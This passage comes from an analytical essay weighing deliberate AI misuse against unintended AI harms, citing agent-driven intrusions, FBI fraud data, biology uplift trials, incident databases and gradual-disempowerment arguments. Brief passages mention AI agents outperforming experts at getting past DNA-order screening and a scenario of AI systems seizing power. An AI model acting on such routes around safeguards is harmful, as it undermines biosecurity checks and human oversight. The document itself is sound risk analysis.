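Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and holding it for ransom, also used Claude. They broke into one software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an airline, attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. CyberScoop highlights another case from the report, in which Chinese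 undergraduates ran an operation to turn software flaws into working attacks.

The undergraduates may matter more than the spies, because AI adds less to what a state service with skilled staff can already do, and there are far more students than state services. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for their ability to coordinate AI through a whole attack.

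Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it says that they "aren't typical misuse". It sees only the misuse it detects among its own users. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, but nobody can repeat the same attack without AI to compare, and ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it had such help. The National (2026) quotes a critic on social media who complained that journalists repeat the company's statements although nobody can verify them. The complaint is fair about the AI's share of the work, which only Anthropic can check in its records. Other claims are easier to check. For example, Microsoft published its own account in July of one technique the espionage group used.

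The company also has mixed motives, because admitting that spies use its product is embarrassing but advertises how capable the product is.

Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

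About 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws (1.4%) are known to have been exploited. The same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, and security staff have to pick them out from twice as many reports. Attackers will also find uses for some of the newest flaws once they have had time to try them. The other flaws have led to no known attack, which may mean that AI is mostly helping people find flaws so that they can be repaired. These figures don't measure damage, since a single flaw in a widely used product can expose hundreds of companies.

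### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts the losses at $893 million. The average losses in the last column are calculated from the wider totals in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

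| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | About 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| Related to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, but that was only 7% of the $8.6 billion Americans reported losing to all investment scams. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was almost the same as in cyber-enabled fraud generally, so these figures don't suggest that AI increases the loss per victim. AI could still help fraudsters reach more people, which average losses don't measure.

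The FBI thinks its figures may be too low, and SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, and many never report the crime. But the $893 million includes the whole loss in every case the FBI linked to AI, even where the fraudster would have succeeded with an ordinary email. The total loss from scams that involved AI is therefore probably higher than $893 million, but the loss that would not have happened without AI could be higher or lower.

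Fraud is malicious, but its harm is spread across hundreds of thousands of people. Older people lose the most. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, those aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties. The children's deaths in Minab, by contrast, were apparently unintended but happened in one building on one morning. Whether someone intended a harm is therefore a separate question from how widely it spreads, and a government that looks mainly for dramatic attacks may neglect a great deal of deliberate crime.

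Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, are also deliberate and widespread. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases are well documented but that systematic data on their number and severity are limited. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave one of the few large estimates in February 2026, when it said that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had reported that somebody had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. That figure comes from surveys, so it depends on what children knew and were willing to tell an interviewer.

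AI is more responsible for fake nude images than for most fraud. Making a convincing fake used to take some skill with editing software, but a "nudify" app needs only a photograph. Many people who now make these images would probably not have learned to do it by hand.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Researchers can measure marginal uplift more directly in biology, by giving AI to some people and only the internet to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers, most of whom work at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants tried to teach themselves a set of tasks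 that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy rather than a dangerous one.

One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Only four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

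So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters also overestimated the novices, expecting 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected those predictions for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by surveying 77 people, including virologists and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction.

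The trial also left out much of what a real attack would involve. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide their work.

Many people took the result as evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. A November reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicates this reading. They went through the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. Only 29 people eventually used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people chose the right pieces, which implied a success rate of 21% and made it look as if most had failed at the bench. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones.

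Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI had often given bad advice at this stage, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is good evidence that better models would help novices choose correctly. But the 41% may overstate how well the rest would have done, because people who worked out the right combination despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench.

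AI makes a larger difference on work that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The AI models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. Almost 90% of the participants said safeguards gave them little difficulty.

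The comparison with experts was uneven because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some participants also found questions from two of the tests online. The comparison between novices with and without AI is more informative, though the sample was small.

Other studies fall between the two. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in laboratory-based work by Britain's AI Security Institute, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. Carrying out such a protocol still requires much more than writing it.

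Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested an unreleased model in a much larger planning exercise with 527 non-experts. The participants planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one.

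Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and in a repeat test the uplift fell below the threshold. Biology showed the least improvement of the four fields, even though graders judged the AI's instructions to be at expert level in 19% of the biological plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are informed guesses about what would have worked. In November 2026 Reflection AI also reported no significant biological uplift from Beam, but its trial was small and involved no laboratory work.

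The improvements in the worked example, fourfold for planning and 1.4-fold in the laboratory, roughly match the main results of Zhang and Hong. The fourfold figure is probably too high. Someone who answers four times as many test questions correctly may not be four times as likely to produce a usable plan, and Gupta and colleagues found much smaller effects when they graded whole plans.

### Does AI provide what attackers lack?

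Sceptics argue that lack of access to AI seldom stops an attacker. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and those who do may lack materials, skill, patience or secrecy. Much of the relevant information is already public. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for untrained people. Fraudsters were also succeeding without AI, and about 96% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came from complaints the agency did not link to AI.

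The usual reply is that this evidence is out of date, because the models in the Active Site trial were from mid-2025. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, leading AI agents match or exceed human experts. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

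Both sides may also be paying too much attention to novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do. They can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. The review finds stronger evidence for digital tasks than for laboratory work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. If trained people gain the most, trials of beginners will underestimate the danger. But there are fewer trained people, and some of them could have done the work without AI.

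The reply is most convincing for cyberattacks, which involve no laboratory work and where AI agents already do most of the work. In biology, it is right that the 2025 trial cannot settle the question for 2026 models, but that does not mean a new trial would have a different result. The 2025 models also had strong scores on biology tests, which led many people to expect them to help more than they did. Repeating the trial with current models, and including some participants with biological training, would provide much better evidence than another test on a computer.

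Some precautions make sense whichever side is right. A company that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA makes an attack less likely whether or not the attacker has a chatbot. Those checks will also need to improve, because AI agents already outperform the median human expert on the *ABC-Bench* task of getting past them.

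## How the two kinds of harm are counted and weighed

Estimates of how much AI harm is deliberate depend a good deal on who is counting and what they count. Researchers using figures from the same public database have reached different answers. Deciding which kind of harm matters more is even harder, because counts don't measure severity and the worst outcomes people fear have not happened.

### Counting by intent

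Hoffmann checked her six mechanisms of harm against a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. AI failure played a part in 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism, and most of the incidents were unintentional. Allowing for sampling error, AI failure probably plays a part in between 38% and 51% of all entries in the database.

In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design. For example, a fake nude picture might come from a general image generator or from a "nudify" app, and outsiders usually see only the picture. Somebody intended harm either way, so these incidents still count as intended harm, but it is hard to know whether the developer shared the user's intention.

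The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a different picture of the same database. It uses a language model to sort 1,600 entries by cause, type of harm and severity, according to its *How is AI harming us?*, and tags about half of them as intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, most of them engaged in fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

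The teams disagree partly because they define intent differently. Hoffmann presumes that a doubtful case was unintentional. The MIT team counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If a company cuts costs in a way it knows will hurt its staff, the harm could count as unintentional under Hoffmann's rule and intentional under MIT's. The database has also kept growing, so a later count will include more of the recent deepfake scams.

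The same MIT definition underlies a much-cited figure based on risks described in publications rather than on incidents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected every risk named in 74 papers and reports that classify the dangers of AI. An updated version from March 2026 lists 1,725 risks, of which the researchers could sort 1,480 by cause. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, while the other 30% had no clear statement of intent.

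The even split reflects what researchers write about. A risk that appears in 20 papers can be listed 20 times, however unlikely it is, and Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity. They also excluded papers on a single sector or type of risk, such as a detailed study of discrimination in lending. In the repository, "intentional" also covers more than malice, because 42% of the risks are attributed to AI systems rather than people. A hypothetical AI that seizes power to pursue its own goal would count as an intentional risk even though no human wanted it to.

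The largest tally comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its tool, which it describes as an automated monitor of media discourse, groups news articles that seem to cover the same event. The list has about 17,000 entries, but these include hazards (events that could have led to harm) as well as actual incidents.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Split by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
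| Hoffmann | Entries in the AI Incident Database, sampled at random | 200 | Mostly unintentional |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries in the AI Incident Database | About 1,600 | About half intentional |
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks named in papers and reports | 1,480 | 35% intentional, 35% unintentional, 30% unclear |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 17,000 | None given |

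Yearly totals have the same weakness. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that totals for past years change because editors keep adding older events.

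### What one entry stands for

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, so, as Hoffmann notes, it over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. A deepfake of a president, for example, is more newsworthy than a harmful shift schedule. Hoffmann suspects that the database under-represents integration harm compared with misuse.

The editors' interests also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries they added between May and July 2026. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the new entries, about one in ten, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was worth doing, because those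 incidents had gone largely unnoticed abroad, but a similar search of welfare tribunals or rejected job applications would have produced a very different set of entries.

Atherton sorted the new entries by theme. Scams and impersonation had 27 entries and political influence had 25. The two themes closest to the welfare, hiring and targeting cases (automated decisions by public bodies, and economic or employment harm) had 13 between them.

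A count also gives every entry the same weight, although entries differ enormously in size. In one, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money from a Florida couple. In another, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The strike on the school in Minab is a single entry, and so is an alleged failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023.

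Rating each entry by severity would help if people could agree on the ratings. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models' ratings matched the reviewers' final verdicts at least as well as the reviewers' ratings had matched each other. That level of agreement is low, so a model that reaches it may only be reproducing a judgement on which experts differ. Ten incidents are also too few to establish how reliable such ratings are.

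*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes from years of practice that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of incidents is unavoidable. A news report may not reveal which system was involved, or whether it used AI. The database's entry for Minab, for example, calls the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled.

Other harms never become entries because they don't happen on a particular date. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Most of these would count as unintentional, so leaving them out makes deliberate harm look relatively more common.

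But the database also misses much crime. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, more than 60 times the number of incidents of every kind that the AI Incident Database recorded for that year. As for unintended harm, the pymetrics screening models alone may have wrongly held back tens of thousands of applications from Black and Asian people. Because both counts omit nearly all cases, their ratio is weak evidence of which kind of harm is more common. The entries are much more useful for Hoffmann's original purpose, finding out how harm comes about.

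### The missing comparison

Incident records also leave out what would have happened without the AI system. Suppose a welfare office's caseworkers wrongly refuse 30,000 of a million applicants a year, and the software that replaces them wrongly refuses 10,000. An incident database could list those 10,000 people, but no database lists the people whom caseworkers would have wrongly refused but the software approved.

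Fewer errors do not guarantee less harm. If *D* is the number of decisions, *q* the share that are wrong and *h* the average harm from a wrong one, the extra harm from the software is

*D* × (*q*ₛ*h*ₛ − *q*ₚ*h*ₚ)

where *s* stands for software and *p* for people. If a wrong refusal by the software costs its victim four times as much, perhaps because nobody can explain or reverse it, the software does a third more harm than the caseworkers while making a third as many errors. Some of its victims will also be people whom the caseworkers would have treated correctly, and an improvement in the average is little comfort to them.

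Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the same point about accidents, which happened long before AI. An AI system could make things worse by making more errors than the people it replaces while being cheap enough to use anyway. It could also make fewer but larger errors, for example where it underpins a connected network that can fail all at once.

Evidence comparing AI with human decision-makers is rare because organisations seldom record their human decisions well enough. Amsterdam had to reconstruct its caseworkers' selections to judge its welfare model, and found bias in both. Researchers could also compare automated and human decisions in pandemic lending in the United States, where automation helped Black-owned firms. These two cases don't support a general rule that automation is more biased or less biased than people.

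The FBI's loss figures for deliberate misuse also do not measure marginal uplift, the additional harm that AI made possible. Figures for both kinds of harm are therefore gross totals, but a policymaker would want to know how much difference AI made.

A rising count of incidents doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, so we should expect more incidents even if each use is safer. The OECD's monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this is poor evidence of safety because the number of articles about new products and share prices has no fixed relation to how often people use AI.

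### A small loss and a vast one

Severity may matter more than frequency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides harm into three levels. Individual and local harms affect particular people or communities. A catastrophe affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, but humanity can recover from it. An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently prevents it from fulfilling its potential. On this scale, every incident in the databases is local, including the Dutch benefits affair and the Minab strike.

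The usual way to compare a common harm with a rare one is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability. In an invented example, 50 million people each lose one day a year to forms, queues and appeals because of faulty automated decisions, a total of about 137,000 years. A deliberate attack with an AI-designed virus would kill a million people, who would each lose 40 years of life, a total of 40 million years.

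| Assumed probability of the attack in a year | Expected loss from the attack | Loss from faulty decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400,000 years | 137,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 years | 137,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 years | 137,000 years |

The attack ranks higher if its probability is above about 1 in 290 a year. Nobody can estimate the chance of something that has never happened precisely enough to know whether it is above that threshold. Someone who thinks that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right should use the average, about 1 in 200, and rank the attack first. But almost all of that average comes from the higher estimate, so the ranking still depends on whether one takes that estimate seriously.

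This problem gets worse as the potential harm grows. If the virus killed everyone alive, it would outrank the faulty decisions at any probability above about 1 in 2.3 million, even without counting future generations. Evidence cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million for an event of this kind. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé wrote in their December 2026 OECD article that the likelihood and severity of many AI risks are both hard to estimate with confidence, because there is little history and the models change quickly.

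The ranking also depends on whether small losses to different people can be added together. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television transmitter and suffering painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match for a great many viewers. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his. By the same reasoning, no number of lost days would outweigh a death, so the attack would rank first in the example at any probability worth considering.

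But the two harms can also be compared before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected loss spread over 8 billion people is about 26 minutes each. Each of the 50 million people who deal with the faulty software loses a day. Someone who compares individuals' prospects instead of adding losses across people would now put the software first, although the attack still has the larger total expected loss.

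Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right, and not only in the case of AI. Anyone who ranks the two kinds of harm has taken a side, often without saying so. Calling a harm "small" can also understate it. A day spent in a queue is a small harm, but the Dutch parents lost homes and custody of their children, and on any plausible view of ethics each of those losses is serious on its own.

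A stronger reason to give extreme risks priority is that some of them are irreversible. The Dutch state can compensate parents and rewrite its rules, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out. This is a reason to spend on prevention early, even without a precise estimate of the probability. However, it supports focusing on misuse only if misuse is the most likely route to irreversible harm, and several philosophers and AI researchers think that unintended harms could also lead to an irreversible outcome.

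### Harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a single overwhelming event, typically caused by an AI far more capable than people, ends human control or human life. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, harms that look local when counted one at a time may belong in the same ranking as an engineered pandemic. Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a deliberately speculative scenario set in 2040.

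Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a closely related argument about a "polycrisis", a set of crises that make one another worse. He argues that AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Together, he argues, these harms do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

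The interaction between harms can account for most of the damage that remains after repair. Suppose disinformation and wrongful automated decisions each cause 100 units of harm a year, and public bodies can repair 80% of either one if it comes alone. Handled separately, each would leave 20 units, or 40 in total. If facing both at once reduces the repair rate to 40%, 120 units remain, three times as much.

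Bales gives several reasons why AI harms might weaken a society's capacity to respond in this way. Rising inequality can cause unrest, as historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggests. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in the British health service. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the consequences, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so. And if disinformation leaves people unsure whom to believe, they will find it harder to agree that there is a problem.

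From there Bales sees three possible routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain power that nobody could take back. Competition might push organisations to hand more decisions to AI systems, which would pursue narrow interests or crude targets such as economic output at the expense of what people value. Or AI systems might seize power because society had become too weak to stop them.

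Bales assumes that people can keep up with the pace of change, that no single actor dominates at the start, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. These assumptions are more modest than those behind many stories of AI takeover. The argument also involves both kinds of harm, since malicious attackers and employers who automate jobs without malice each make the harm the other causes harder to repair.

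*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes harm that requires even less malice. David Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, co-wrote it. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does most of the work and produces most of the revenue, that reason weakens.

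People would still have votes and consumer choices, but these would carry less influence. A strike is no threat to an employer who needs no workers, and a soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd no longer matters if machines do the policing. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need human labour could use their wealth to get laws passed that make it easier to do without people. Each decision to use AI might be sensible for whoever makes it, and an organisation that refused could lose out to its competitors. Humans might permanently lose control even if no machine rebelled and nobody planned it.

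### Do slow harms correct themselves?

One objection is that slow harms leave time to notice and fix them, and the evidence for this is better than pessimists allow. Australia abandoned income averaging after four years, and the Dutch courts gave up the all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law in 2019. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a three-month pilot. Democracies have also dealt with slow harms from many earlier technologies, including smog, leaded petrol and unsafe factories.

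A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose AI adds *h* units of new harm each year and society repairs a share *r* of the accumulated harm. The total will level off at *h*/*r*. With 10 new units a year, it settles at 50 if the repair rate is 20% and at 200 if the rate is 5%. The optimists assume, in effect, that *r* stays roughly constant, so harm stops growing at some tolerable level.

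Kasirzadeh and Bales think accumulated harm may reduce the repair rate, *r*. If *r* starts at 20% and falls by 0.1 percentage points for each unit of accumulated harm, the total levels off at about 68 units with 9 new units a year, but never levels off with 11. A society just below such a tipping point would look much like a safe one, so its past success at repairing harm would be poor evidence that it could keep doing so.

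The model's numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any real society has a tipping point of this kind, but the model helps interpret the historical evidence. Courts, ombudsmen, journalists and opposition politicians forced the Dutch and Australian governments to change course when those institutions were working fairly well. The cases are good evidence that a working democracy corrects this sort of harm, usually late, but they cannot show whether it would do so after AI had damaged the press or the courts.

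A more serious objection is that the causal steps are untested. Bales describes the final step to catastrophe as speculative and claims only that the whole sequence is plausible enough to deserve study. Even the better-studied early steps are uncertain. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, and economists disagree about whether automation will reduce the demand for labour for long. If someone gave the three steps of the argument probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be an alarming 2%. Changing the last figure to 0.05% would reduce it to 1 in 5,000, and no existing evidence favours one figure over the other.

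Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other accidents, and AI might strengthen cyber defence or make public services more capable. Bales mentions these possibilities but sets them aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is legitimate in a study of threats, but it means the paper cannot support a claim about what is likely. One could draw a similar diagram of mutually reinforcing harms for electricity or cars by leaving out their benefits.

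Another challenge to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that governments do not always neglect people whose taxes they can do without. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy with generous public services. This doesn't refute the argument, because many other oil states are autocracies and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. But it suggests that such institutions, if established beforehand, can keep a government responsive for decades after it stops depending on its citizens for money. No one knows whether they could do so if AI also replaced officials, soldiers and journalists.

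The argument about extreme misuse also has untested steps, but researchers have begun to test some of them, for instance by having novices do laboratory work with a chatbot's help. No comparable tests exist yet for the argument about accumulation, though some of its links could be studied now. Researchers could check whether people who lose work to automation become more receptive to disinformation, or whether agencies hit by large cyberattacks take longer to answer complaints about their own errors.

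The Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé article recommends a guide, produced with support from the Montreal research institute Mila, that does not rely on a probability. It advises policymakers to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and preserve the capacity to adapt. In the simple model, this means protecting *r*. The advice makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because resilience costs money and someone still has to decide which vulnerability to fix first.

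The speed of repair is easier to measure than the probability of collapse. One could record the time from the first documented warning about a faulty system to its correction. In the Netherlands, about two years passed between the Ombudsman's report on 232 families and the court ruling that ended the all-or-nothing rule. In the American military, an analyst recorded the changes at the Minab site in 2019, and the target database was still wrong seven years later.

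## Whether attention to bad actors hides other harms

The complaint that talk of hackers and terrorists hides other harms from AI combines three separate claims:

- People take intended harm more seriously than unintended harm of the same size.
- News coverage and public debate favour intended harm.
- This attention leaves people less concerned about diffuse harm, which builds up over many people or years without a dramatic event, or makes them do less about it.

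Attention to bad actors would hide other AI harms only if it made people less concerned about them, and unequal coverage doesn't show that it does. A newspaper could print ten stories about deepfakes for every story about algorithms that score welfare claimants without making its readers any less worried about those algorithms.

### How intent changes the size of a harm

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested how intent affects judgments of harm in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment had cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, others that he had made the poor investment deliberately so that the staff would work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who thought he had acted deliberately rated the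 harm 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

A high rating might only express disapproval, so Ames and Fiske ran another experiment that asked for a dollar estimate. The 55 participants read about a town that had run short of water, saw a list of the resulting losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. Those who believed that nobody had meant to cause the shortage guessed $2,753 on average. Those who believed that a man had diverted the water on purpose guessed $5,120, which is 79% too high.

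*Intent to Harm*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, adds that people still overestimated the damage when they could earn money for accuracy. They did so even when they had a separate box for punitive damages, so they were probably not just inflating the total to punish the man. Ames and Fiske think people who want to blame someone build a case against him and so see more damage.

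Accounts differ on what the other group in the water experiment read about. The publisher says it was a drought, while Scientific American describes an accidental diversion. If it was a drought, the experiment compared a harm that somebody caused with one that nobody caused. In that case, the effect may be smaller for unintended harm from AI, because most of it involves somebody who could have been more careful.

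The losses also appeared in quick succession, which made errors easy. An official with the figures on paper would not be off by more than $2,000. Intent seems more likely to affect public policy earlier, when someone decides which harms are worth counting.

Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*. Their study used different stories, so it supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the original experiment. They asked 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 other people to rate harms from 1 to 9, and all three groups rated deliberate harms as worse than equally serious accidental ones.

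Baez and colleagues conclude that legal experience reduces some biases, partly because the judges and lawyers rated accidental harms lower than other participants did. But they rated deliberate harms about as high as the others did, so the gap between accidental and deliberate harms was wider among the professionals. Legal training seems to have strengthened the effect of intent on judgments of how large a harm is.

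*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports another large gap. Participants rated the harm of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when the person responsible had bad intentions and at 2.32 when the intentions were good. This gap is weaker evidence of a mistake, because an insult may hurt more when somebody means it.

### Outrage at software

If people react less strongly to harm without a motive, they may also react less strongly to harm caused by software. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies that tested this. The studies used stories like that of Amazon's program for rating job applicants, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human recruiter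 did. They also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decision and were less likely to hold the company legally liable. The participants included employees of Norwegian technology firms and members of the public.

Yochanan Bigman later co-wrote a paper that found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought sexism was a stronger motive when an algorithm did something than when a person did the same thing. The short conference abstract does not explain the difference.

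*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) may help to reconcile the findings. It found that discrimination increased the blame people gave to an AI system's developer and user, but apparently not to the system itself. People may therefore react strongly to a biased algorithm if a story makes clear who built it and who chose to use it. There is fairly good evidence that intent makes a harm seem larger, but nobody has established that people reliably care less when software causes the harm.

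### What the news covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 English-language articles that reported harm or possible harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarised each harm and sorted it into one of seven categories. For each of three categories, the table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned it. The shares overlap because one article can mention several harms.

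| Country | Malicious actors and misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% | 24.2% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% | 20.2% |

Misuse appeared in 1.3 to 2.2 times as many articles as discrimination, depending on the country. But socioeconomic and environmental harm, including inequality and damage to the economy, got more coverage than misuse in the United States and South Africa, and nearly as much in Britain. The press seems to give more coverage to bad actors than to biased decisions, but not to ignore diffuse harm in general. The category that includes over-reliance on AI got the least coverage, about 9% of articles. Automation bias falls in that category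 and may have been a factor in cases as different as the English-language tests and military targeting.

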